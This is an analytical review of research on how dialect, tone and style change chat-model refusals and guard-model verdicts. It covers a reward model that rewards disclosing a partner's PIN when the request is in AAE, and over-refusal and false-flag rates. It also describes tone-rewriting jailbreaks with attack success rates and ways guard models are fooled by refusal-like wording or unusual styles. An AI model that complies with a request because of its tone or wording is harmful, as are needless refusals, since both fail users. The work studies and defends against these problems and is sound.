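A chat model might treat AAE differently because of the reward model that scored its replies during training. Mire and colleagues found that agreement with human preferences dropped on AAE in all 17 reward models they tested, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Some mistakes involved refusals. Given "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model gave the higher score to a reply that refused. Given "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to a reply that supplied a number. Another favored a supportive answer about where to have a sick dog put down when the replies were in standard English, but a flat refusal when they were in AAE. A chat model trained on such scores could learn to make both kinds of error.

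These results come from AAE that software produced by applying rules to standard English. On those texts, all 17 reward models scored standard English higher than AAE. On pairs written by people, six scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt before them, which reward models don't normally score. Even so, the evidence that reward models score standard English higher depends heavily on artificial AAE.

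The bias could also begin in pretraining, when a language model learns from huge collections of web text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the dialect tool built from tweets to search 12 such collections. In most of them, the tool classified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAE. Some of the shortage in C4, a widely used collection, comes from a list of blocked words. By the paper's counts, the list removed 37% of the documents classified as AAE but about 8% of all documents.

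Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters that developers use to select training text by language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove text classified as AAE than text classified as white-aligned English. But the tool that classified the text by dialect works poorly on web pages. When native speakers read a sample from C4, they found AAE features in only 23% of the texts that the tool had scored above 90% for AAE. Many of the texts classified as AAE were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a quality filter ought to remove. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real AAE conversation than AAE tweets or hip hop lyrics.

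A shortage of dialect examples can cause errors in a small classifier. When Kim and colleagues trained one only on standard English, its false positive rates on the five dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points. The gap was 0.1 points when dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so real speech would probably be harder to learn.

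Haq and Saldías cite the studies of reward models and pretraining filters to explain their results. Neither study measured refusals by a finished chat model. In the Gemma experiment, results for AAE and standard English hardly differed, so there was little for reward models or filters to explain.

### What a decisive test needs

A decisive test would use both harmful and harmless requests and report, for each dialect, how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones. Researchers would also count explicit refusals separately from requests for clarification, and check whether the answers to harmful requests were harmful.

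Native speakers would write the whole request in matched versions, with equal amounts of swearing and slang. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that tests with artificial AAE underestimate the effects of the real dialect. Its dataset pairs 17,479 real tweets with standard English translations, and three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000. Researchers could build pairs of requests the same way, from AAE to standard English, although the tweets themselves are not requests to a chatbot.

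A test that separates dialect from stated identity would need versions of each request in both dialects, with and without a stated race, plus one with an introduction that does not mention race. Using several wordings of each version would keep one odd phrase from deciding the result. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between AAE and the control in Gemma's results, researchers would need about 10,000 harmless requests per version, or fewer if they compared the same requests across versions.

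## Polite, fearful and curious versions of harmful requests

If a chat model treats rough language as a warning sign, it may also answer harmful requests too readily when they are worded pleasantly. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tested this by rewriting harmful requests in eleven tones, such as angry, polite, fearful and curious. They report that changing the tone raised the share of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points. Part of that rise probably comes from giving each request eleven attempts instead of one. Still, fearful and curious requests drew more harmful answers than polite ones, and hostile requests drew few.

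### The requests, the models and the judge

Panda and Rai took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 156 each from MultiJail and JailbreakHub. They produced the toned versions in two ways. In one, they used a fixed template for each tone to add text around the unchanged request. In the other, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the whole request. They told GPT-4.1 to keep the meaning but do not report checking that it did.

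The researchers sent every version to 16 chat models, including several sizes of Llama and Qwen2.5, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. GPT-4.1 then labeled each answer ethical or unethical. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, averaged across the 16 models.

| Collection | Original requests | Fixed templates | GPT-4.1 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
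| HarmBench | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| MultiJail | 5% | 20% | 29% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 45% | 49% |

The templates test tone better because the request inside them stays the same. The rewrites had higher success rates in 39 of 48 comparisons, but some of that advantage may come from changes in meaning.

Panda and Rai say that larger models do not solve the problem. Size helped within the Qwen2.5 family, where the rate for HarmBench rewrites fell from 74% for the smallest model to 7% for the largest. But among the Llama models, the rate was 19.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 63% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

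Two people labeled 400 answers to check GPT-4.1's performance as a judge. GPT-4.1 disagreed with them on 7.5%, mostly because it missed harmful content. However, all 400 were answers to the original requests, so the check does not show how well GPT-4.1 judges answers to requests reworded to change their tone. The "unethical" label also covers answers of very different severity. One answer that the paper presents as a safety failure lists everyday ways infections spread, such as coughing and shaking hands.

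### Which tones drew harmful answers

The next table gives the attack success rate for each tone, averaged across the models.

| Tone | HarmBench | MultiJail | JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Fearful | 13.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Compassionate | 12.2% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Sad | 9.8% | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| Polite | 7.8% | 4.4% | 11.7% |
| Flattering | 7.3% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
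| Desperate | 4.7% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Angry | 4.4% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Threatening | 2.8% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Scolding | 2.7% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

On HarmBench, curious requests succeeded almost twice as often as polite ones and about five times as often as threatening ones. The order was similar on MultiJail. Tone made little difference on JailbreakHub, where the highest and lowest success rates were about three percentage points apart. Most of the JailbreakHub requests that succeeded in a fearful tone had also succeeded in their original wording, whereas about three quarters of those on HarmBench had originally failed.

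Pleasantness does not explain the order. Fear and sadness are unpleasant, yet both succeeded more often than politeness and flattery. Desperation is close to fear, but its success rate was about a third as high. Curiosity is not especially warm, though it suggests an innocent reason for asking. Panda and Rai think that models learn from ordinary text to respond helpfully to such tones, while safety training concentrates on harmful requests in neutral wording. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

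The low rates for hostile tones suggest that the models refused those requests more often, although the judge recorded only whether an answer was harmful. Refusing hostile requests more often offers little protection, since an attacker can easily drop the hostility. It may also lead models to refuse harmless requests from angry people, but Panda and Rai tested only harmful requests, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

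Changing the tone of a written request means changing its words, so the effect of tone is hard to separate from the effect of meaning. In speech, the tone can change while the words stay the same. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) gave models that accept audio the same harmful instructions in the same voice but with different emotions. Some emotions led to far more unsafe answers than others, and moderate emotion was often riskier than strong emotion.

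### One attempt or eleven

The 57-point rise comes from Llama 3.2 3B, which gave harmful answers to 7.0% of the original HarmBench requests and 64.5% of the rewritten ones. Panda and Rai do not state how they combined the results for eleven tones into one figure, but they write that the largest rises show that "at least one" tone can get past a model's safeguards. This suggests that they counted a request as a success if any of its eleven versions got a harmful answer.

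The HarmBench results support this reading, because every figure for an individual model is a multiple of 0.5%, which is one request out of 200. If Panda and Rai had averaged over all 2,200 toned versions, most of the figures would not be multiples of 0.5%. Counting a request as successful if any of its toned versions succeeded would also explain why the average for rewrites on HarmBench, 36%, is so far above the rate for any single tone.

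Extra attempts raise the success rate even if tone has no effect. Suppose that every rewording of a request has a 5% chance of drawing a harmful answer, whatever its tone. The chance that at least one of eleven independent attempts succeeds is then:

1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse the others, so the increase would be smaller. Scoring eleven neutral rewordings of each request in the same way would have measured this increase. The high figures don't isolate the effect of tone, but they are still a reasonable guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve, because an attacker can also try eleven times.

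The results for single tones cannot fill this gap because they may use a different scale. On JailbreakHub, the original requests succeeded 32% of the time, but no tone exceeded 12.8%. If these figures share a scale, every tone made the requests much less successful, which is hard to reconcile with the higher rates that Panda and Rai report for toned requests on all 16 models. Their appendix does not explain the difference. Readers can reasonably compare the tones with one another, but not with the original requests.

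### Distress and newer models

In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, adding a statement of distress did not make the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with none of them, whether the user sounded calm or distressed. Qwen3 8B complied with 1.6% of the calm versions and 0.5% of the distressed ones.

Their statements only described how the user felt, while the fearful versions in *Say It Differently* also changed how the user approached the model. That difference may matter more than the fear. But the evidence on distress is mixed. Miao and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, *FreakOut-LLM*, in which stressful material made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

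Grok 4 was the newest model that Panda and Rai tested. Rewriting harmful requests raised their success rate against it from 14.0% to 28.5% on HarmBench and from 9.6% to 39.1% on MultiJail, but only from 9.0% to 9.6% on JailbreakHub. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Neither Panda and Rai nor Miao and colleagues tested the leading models of 2026, so their figures are weak evidence of how often a change of tone would work on those models.

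### Rewriting every request in a neutral tone

As a defense, Panda and Rai propose having GPT-4.1 rewrite each request in a neutral tone before it reaches the chat model. When they tested this on harmful requests that had been reworded in different tones, the average attack success rate fell from 36% to 11% on HarmBench, from 29% to 8% on MultiJail and from 49% to 6% on JailbreakHub.

On the first two collections, the defense brought the success rate back to roughly that of the original requests, as it should if it removes only the tone. On JailbreakHub, it lowered the rate well below that level. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 60.9% to 7.0%, compared with 49.4% for the original requests, so the defense must have removed something besides the added tone.

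The original requests may have contained wording designed to get around safeguards, since JailbreakHub comes from a study of jailbreak prompts that people had used in practice. GPT-4.1 had instructions to keep its rewrites short and natural, so it may have cut that wording. It may also have softened some requests or declined to rewrite them, in which case the chat model never received the harmful request. Any of these would make the defense more useful, but the drop would then not measure how much tone matters.

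Panda and Rai nevertheless treat the drop as evidence that tone has a causal effect. This would be convincing if each request had eleven neutral versions and counted as a success when any of them worked. If each request had only one neutral version, some of the drop would come from having fewer attempts. They do not report which design they used.

Rewording a request can also make matters worse. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven defenses on six chat models, using harmful requests from XSTest. One defense was self-paraphrase, in which the model rewords a request before answering it. The table shows how often the models accepted harmful requests with and without self-paraphrase.

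| Model | No defense | Self-paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 24.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 31.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.5% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 19.1% |

Acceptance rose for five of the six models, probably because the rewording kept the harmful purpose but made some requests sound milder. This shows that the result depends on how the rewriter changes a harmful request that is already plain. It does not directly test the defense in *Say It Differently*, because these requests had no added tone to remove and the models were much weaker than GPT-4.1.

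The same comparison shows why defenses also need testing on harmless requests. Self-Defend blocked the most harmful requests, cutting their acceptance to between 0% and 8.5%, but it also led Gemma 2 to refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. Panda and Rai ran only harmful requests through their neutral rewriter, so they could not measure its effect on false refusals or on the quality of ordinary answers.

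They also did not test attackers who adapt to the defense, or compare it with training-based defenses. It would also be useful to compare it with asking GPT-4.1 whether each request is harmful. A developer who can afford to have GPT-4.1 rewrite every message can probably afford that too.

### When the emotion matters to the answer

Rewriting requests in a neutral tone removes emotion even when it matters to safety. If someone in despair asks about dangerous doses of a drug, the rewrite may leave only a question about dosage, and the model could give a factual answer to a person who needs help urgently.

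Emotion also matters when the model is right to refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which examines how chat models word their refusals, cautions that moral criticism may deepen the distress of a user who is already upset. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a prompt that tells models to acknowledge the user's underlying need, explain the problem and suggest something constructive. Refusals written with this prompt scored 28% higher for quality than those written with a generic prompt. Neither paper tested neutral rewriting, but if one model removes the signs of distress from a request, a second model that sees only the rewritten version cannot respond to them.

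A correction can make answers less sympathetic even when it leaves the user's words unchanged. When Miao and colleagues used one to reduce false refusals, 9 of Llama 3.1 8B's 30 empathetic answers became purely direct, as did 18 of Qwen3 8B's 61. Some users may prefer a direct answer, and the correction also meant that more users got an answer. Neutral rewriting might similarly help distressed users get answers to harmless requests.

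A developer could send the neutral version to a guard model and the original to the chat model. The guard model would classify the request without its tone, and the chat model could still respond to the user's distress. But any tone that an attacker had added would also reach the chat model, so the defense would depend more heavily on the guard model. The guard model's input would also lack any signs of despair from a person asking about drug doses.

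### Does tone change helpfulness in general?

Tone might affect how models respond to harmful requests only because it affects how they respond to all requests. If a model answers users who sound curious more fully and willingly whatever they ask, the results in *Say It Differently* reflect a general tendency more than a specific weakness in safety training.

Studies of politeness give this idea limited support. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) gave four models 570 multiple-choice questions in seven tones, from flattering to threatening, and repeated the test ten times. The table shows the tones in which each model was most and least accurate.

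| Model | Most accurate | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rude, 89.0% | Neutral, 87.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | Very rude, 87.0% | Polite, 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Neutral, 90.1% | Rude, 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Neutral, 88.3% | Rude, 85.3% |

The differences are at most three points, and they do not favor the same tone in every model. Answer length varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers to neutral prompts were 44% shorter than its answers to polite ones. But the prompts also contained different instructions, which could have changed answer length whatever the tone. The neutral prompt's instruction was to answer with a single letter, the polite one's was to evaluate the question carefully, and the rude one's was to give no extra text.

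Other studies of answer quality also disagree about politeness. In the 2025 version of *Mind Your Tone*, rude prompts scored 84.8% and polite ones 80.8%, a difference of two questions out of 50. A larger 2026 version with the same title found that the effect depended heavily on the model. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, the largest statistically significant loss from very rude prompts was 3.2 points, for Llama 4 Scout on philosophy questions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect in any subject. *No Universal Courtesy* found that politeness had no significant effect on answer quality in English, but that rude prompts in Spanish got better answers than friendly, polite ones.

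Given these results, a large drop in capability when users are rude is unlikely to explain why hostile requests drew few harmful answers. The results are weaker evidence about whether rudeness makes models less willing to answer, because models rarely refuse exam questions. None of these studies tested fear, curiosity or compassion.

The evidence for a general effect on willingness is mixed. In the experiment on feared words, words for a style of writing lowered refusals of both harmless and harmful requests, which fits such an effect. The results for distress fit less well, because it made models less willing to answer harmless requests but not more willing to answer harmful ones.

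If a curious tone makes a model more willing to answer all requests, it also prevents some false refusals. Defending against harmful requests by rewriting every request in a neutral tone would then bring those refusals back.

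## Training guard models to judge meaning rather than wording

Developers can train a guard model to rely less on wording when it judges a request. This adds no computation once the model is in use, whereas rewriting every request in a neutral tone means running a second model on each message. Some researchers have trained guard models on several wordings of the same message. Others have changed which cues appear in harmful and harmless training examples, or switched off the parts of an already trained model that respond to a misleading cue.

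### One score for every wording

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) proposes a way to train guard models to score every wording of a response alike. In one test it describes, a guard model scored responses from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with anything below 0.5 counted as unsafe. The model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which classified the second refusal as unsafe.

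The two researchers, who work at Qualcomm, started with chat model responses to prompts from ToxiGen. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, reworded each response several times and then discarded any version that it judged to have a different meaning. The guard model scores the versions that remain, and a rule turns those scores into one shared target. Training then reduces this loss, in which p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the n versions:

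loss = (|p₁ − target| + |p₂ − target| + … + |pₙ − target|) ÷ n

The loss is the average distance between the scores and the target. The method needs no human labels, because the target comes from the guard model's own scores.

Training a guard model toward the average of its scores can teach it the wrong answer. Suppose four versions of a harmful response score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.98. The model is right about the first three and badly wrong about the fourth. The average of all four is 0.51, just above the dividing line, so training toward it would teach the model to call every version safe.

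Pinneri and Louizos use a "skew-aware" target instead. They convert each score to log odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and check whether a few versions lie far from the rest. The target is the 25th percentile if the outliers are high, the 75th if they are low, and the 40th, a slightly cautious choice, if the scores are roughly symmetric. In the example, the log odds are −0.85, −0.62, −0.41 and a high outlier of 3.89. The 25th percentile, interpolated between the two lowest values, is −0.68, which converts back to a score of 0.34. Training toward this target lowers the 0.98 score and barely changes the other three.

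Outliers alone cannot explain why averaging makes a guard model lenient overall, because one very low score can also pull the average below 0.5 when the other three scores are safe. The mix of examples probably matters more. The reported percentages suggest that the test data contained well over a thousand responses that a guard model confidently rated safe, but a few dozen at most that it confidently rated unsafe. If the training data had a similar mix, a model could reduce the loss by scoring everything as safe. After training with averages, some of the guard models no longer rated any response confidently unsafe.

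### Flip rates and accuracy

The table shows the results of training with the skew-aware target. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a collection of responses that people have labeled safe or unsafe.

| Guard model | Label flip rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
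| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Pinneri and Louizos calculated these flip rates by sorting the responses into three groups by their original scores and taking a simple average of the groups' rates. For Llama Guard 3 8B before training, the rates were 50% for confidently unsafe responses, 83.3% for ambiguous ones and 0.25% for confidently safe ones, which average 44.5%. Most responses seem to have been in the confidently safe group, so the share of all responses that flipped must have been much lower.

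The grouping can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model's scores less extreme, divides all the log odds by the same number. It never moves a score across 0.5, so it cannot change any label. Yet Pinneri and Louizos report that it cut the flip rate among ShieldGemma's ambiguous responses from 50% to 3%. The rate could fall only because responses moved from one group to another. Their own training also shifts the scores, so some of the improvement in the table may come from the same effect.

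The gains in accuracy are better evidence that the verdicts improved, because a guard model can be consistently wrong. Five of the six models gained between 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points, whereas accuracy fell slightly when averages were the training target. Even after training, however, ShieldGemma was right less than half the time.

The method also depends on rewordings that keep the original meaning. One of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", although the second sentence is ordinary security advice. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B scored them 0.21 and 0.90, with lower scores meaning less safe. Afterward it scored them 0.12 and 0.44, so the scores were closer but the model now flagged both sentences.

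### Styles the guard models had not seen

Pinneri and Louizos then tested responses rewritten in four styles that were absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. The next table shows how often at least one rewording changed a guard model's verdict to unsafe, counting only responses that the model had confidently rated safe.

| Guard model | Ordinary rewordings, before training | Unseen styles, before training | Unseen styles, after training |
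|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.06% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.77% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

Before training, an unusual style changed these verdicts far more often than ordinary rewording did, and training made the problem worse for three of the six models. For all six, training reduced verdict changes among responses confidently rated unsafe, so the trained models were less likely to pass a harmful response because of its style. But results were mixed for harmless responses that sound odd, which are closer to the case of a harmless person who sounds rough.

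One likely reason is that the training never varied tone. The researchers instructed the language model to preserve both meaning and tone when rewording text, so the guard models did not see angry and calm versions of the same message. The researchers also reworded chat models' responses rather than users' requests, where a user's anger or dialect appears. One printed example contains "ain't" and "dat", but one sentence is too little to test how the guard models handle dialect.

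Researchers have applied the same principle, usually called consistency training, to chat models. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training a chat model to refuse a disguised harmful request just as it refuses the plain version. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes training meant to keep a model's internal activity the same across versions of a prompt. Among other problems, it addresses users who express frustration over several turns to change the model's behavior. This is closer to the problem of angry users, although the frustration is a deliberate tactic.

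### Harmful responses that sound like refusals

A guard model that checks responses can also learn to treat polite refusal wording as a sign of safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that typical refusal wording could lead guard models to pass a response that also contained harmful content.

Guard models can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is safe, probably because of imbalanced training data. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled harmless. In GR-Train, the dataset used to train GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. The imbalance arises because developers often collect safe responses from chat models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without it.

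WildGuard had the highest failure rate of the nine guard models tested. Refusal wording changed its verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the harmful responses in its own test set, while unrelated sentences did so for only 0.7%. Two guard models trained on a different collection, Aegis 2.0, failed about 5% of the time, hardly more often than with unrelated sentences. Aegis 2.0 contains 5,200 added safe responses that include offers of other help, explanations of the possible harm and changes of subject, so its safe responses do not all sound like refusals. The lower failure rate is consistent with this difference in training data, but the guard models also differ in other ways, and nobody trained the same model on both collections to compare them.

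Feng and colleagues' remedy, known as masking, works on a finished guard model. They leave its weights unchanged and give an on/off switch to each attention head, which carries information between words, and to each neuron, which processes information at a single word. An automatic search then divides these components into two groups. With only the first group on, the model should give correct verdicts. With only the second group on, it should make the mistakes that refusal wording causes. The search minimizes:

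loss = 10 × error of the first group + error of the second group + 10 × size of the second group

The last term keeps the second group small. The researchers then switch that group off permanently. For each model, they needed at most 300 examples of the mistake and 150 ordinary examples, and they removed 0.7% to 8.6% of the components.

Masking cut the average failure rate of seven guard models from 16.4% to 3.4%. It also worked on two collections that the researchers had not used in the search. The table shows the results on WildGuard's test set. The last two columns show how many of its 1,406 harmless responses each model flagged without any added wording, calculated from the F1 and recall that Feng and colleagues report.

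| Guard model | Failures before | Failures after | Harmless flagged before | Harmless flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 37.7% | 2.9% | 29 | 47 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 11.7% | 42 | 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 8.5% | 42 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 0.4% | 79 | 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 0.4% | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 0.4% | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 0% | 69 | 72 |

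Average F1 hardly changed after masking, so Feng and colleagues conclude that masking broadly preserved normal performance. But F1 can stay the same when one kind of error falls and the other rises. After masking, the seven models together caught 100 more harmful responses but also flagged 200 more harmless ones. Every model flagged more harmless responses, and both Llama Guard models flagged more than twice as many as before. Masking evidently made the models somewhat stricter in general as well as less sensitive to refusal wording. That may suit a service whose main concern is missed harm, but it does not help people whose harmless messages a guard model already flags.

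### Harmful and harmless examples with the same vocabulary

Developers can also prevent a shortcut by putting the same cues into both harmful and harmless training examples. The company Astroware AI and India's Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences used this method to build two guard models for checking requests, described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). The models have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and anyone can download them.

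The builders first wrote a safety policy with 2,940 narrow subcategories. Language models then generated requests for each harmful subcategory, along with harmless requests on the same topic that use much of the same vocabulary. A word such as "accelerant" appears both in requests about committing arson and in requests about investigating it. The builders also gave both kinds of request the same role-play frames and unusual formatting, so that neither the frames nor the formatting would signal harm. Of the 1.26 million requests in the collection, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are everyday requests.

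On seven English test collections, the smaller model flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The report gives two false positive rates for the larger model, 3.5% and 4.7%. The builders reviewed many of the apparent errors and judged that nearly all the false positives were real mistakes, with only 3% caused by wrong labels in the tests.

The models did much worse on PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages. The smaller model flagged 22.1% of its harmless English requests, about five times the model's rate on the other tests. One possible reason is that the builders based their own data on requests from the training portions of several of the original test collections, so those tests resembled what the guard model had already seen. The smaller model flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The larger model still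 flagged more than half in each group. Balancing vocabulary in English did not make the models judge meaning equally well in other languages.

These results also don't measure how much the matched requests helped, because the report compares HaloGuard with other developers' guard models, which differ in size, training data and policy. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a later guard model, which checks responses as a chat model writes them. The first version of this later model often classified the user's prompt instead of the response. When one prompt had both a safe and an unsafe response, the model classified both correctly only 13.9% of the time.

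In one experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the guard model's false positive rate but also cut the share of harmful material it caught by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had learned to treat whole topics as safe. They then tried matched pairs, with different language models writing the safe and unsafe halves. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on six ordinary tests rose by only 0.16 points. They think the guard model had partly learned a new shortcut, which was to tell the two language models' writing apart.

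In the final data, the same language model writes both halves of a pair. The data also include responses that start with a refusal or warning before turning harmful, and the labels mark where the harm begins. This addresses the gap that Feng and colleagues found in WildGuardMix. The released model is an average of the first version and one retrained on the new pairs. It made 912 false positives on the six tests, down from 1,465, and its average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

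The improvement may be smaller on other data. The team kept the test responses out of the training data, but it chose which weaknesses to fix by looking at the same six tests it used for the final scores.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that training a guard model on blunter and milder wordings of both harmful and harmless requests made it catch more harm. But adding harmless requests that look dangerous taught it to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

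### Safety examples in matching styles

Similar shortcuts can arise when a developer fine-tunes a chat model. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on harmless requests for answers in a particular format or genre, such as a list, a poem or a legal document. The models then became more likely to comply with harmful requests in the same style. Every training example in that style had been harmless and had received a helpful answer, so the models had apparently learned to associate the style with complying.

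Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds a few harmful requests with safe responses to the training data and puts them in the same style as the rest. They used 50 such examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. The middle column gives the results for safety examples left in their original, mixed styles.

| Style of training data | No safety examples | Mixed styles | SafeStyle |
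|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching the style made little difference for lists but a large one for poems, news stories and legal documents. Two other chat models also became safer in all six styles with SafeStyle than with mixed-style examples. Their ordinary answers were similar in quality with either kind of safety data.

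The main experiments did not measure false refusals, although SafeStyle could make a chat model too strict because it adds refusals in a given style without adding harmless requests that look dangerous. The risk may be small with so few examples, but a similar imbalance caused problems in the HaloGuard experiment, where training on harmless examples without harmful partners made a guard model too lenient and lowered its recall.

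### Have any of these methods been tested on tone or dialect?

The table compares the remedies by the cue they address and by how close their tests came to tone, swearing or dialect.

| Remedy | Cue it addresses | Closest test of tone, swearing or dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinneri and Louizos | Any change of wording | Four theatrical or formal styles |
| Masking | Refusal wording | None |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Topic words and framing | One insult with swearing, without error rates |
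| *HaloGuard 2.0* | The user's prompt and topic words | None |
| SafeStyle | Format and genre | Six formats and genres |

HaloGuard comes closest to addressing rudeness directly. Its builders name an aggressive register as one reason guard models flag ordinary requests, and they counter it with everyday harmless requests. They also told translators to keep slang and informality. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, an insult with swearing gets a harm score near zero because it does not ask for anything harmful. But the paper gives no error rates for rude or profane requests, and it leaves out a standard test of toxic language because it treats toxicity as a separate task.

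None of these studies tested African American English (AAE) or compared the same harmless request with and without swearing. Pinneri and Louizos's method could in principle use such pairs, since it accepts any set of wordings, but its targets could spread a bias against AAE to standard English. Suppose a harmless message scores 0.98 in standard English, and three versions in AAE score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. These are the same four scores as in the earlier example, so the skew-aware target is again 0.34. Training would teach the guard model to flag the message consistently in both dialects.

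Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which versions the model has judged correctly. For dialect, they would have to start with correctly labeled messages, have speakers of African American English (AAE) rewrite them in the dialect, and train the model to give every version the original's label. They would also need to include harmful messages in AAE, so that the model did not learn to treat the dialect as a sign of safety.

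Some policies, such as Aegis, prohibit profanity, so a guard model that ignored swearing would be wrong under them. A developer would have to separate the rule against profanity from the rules about harm before training a model to give polite and profane versions of a request the same verdict.
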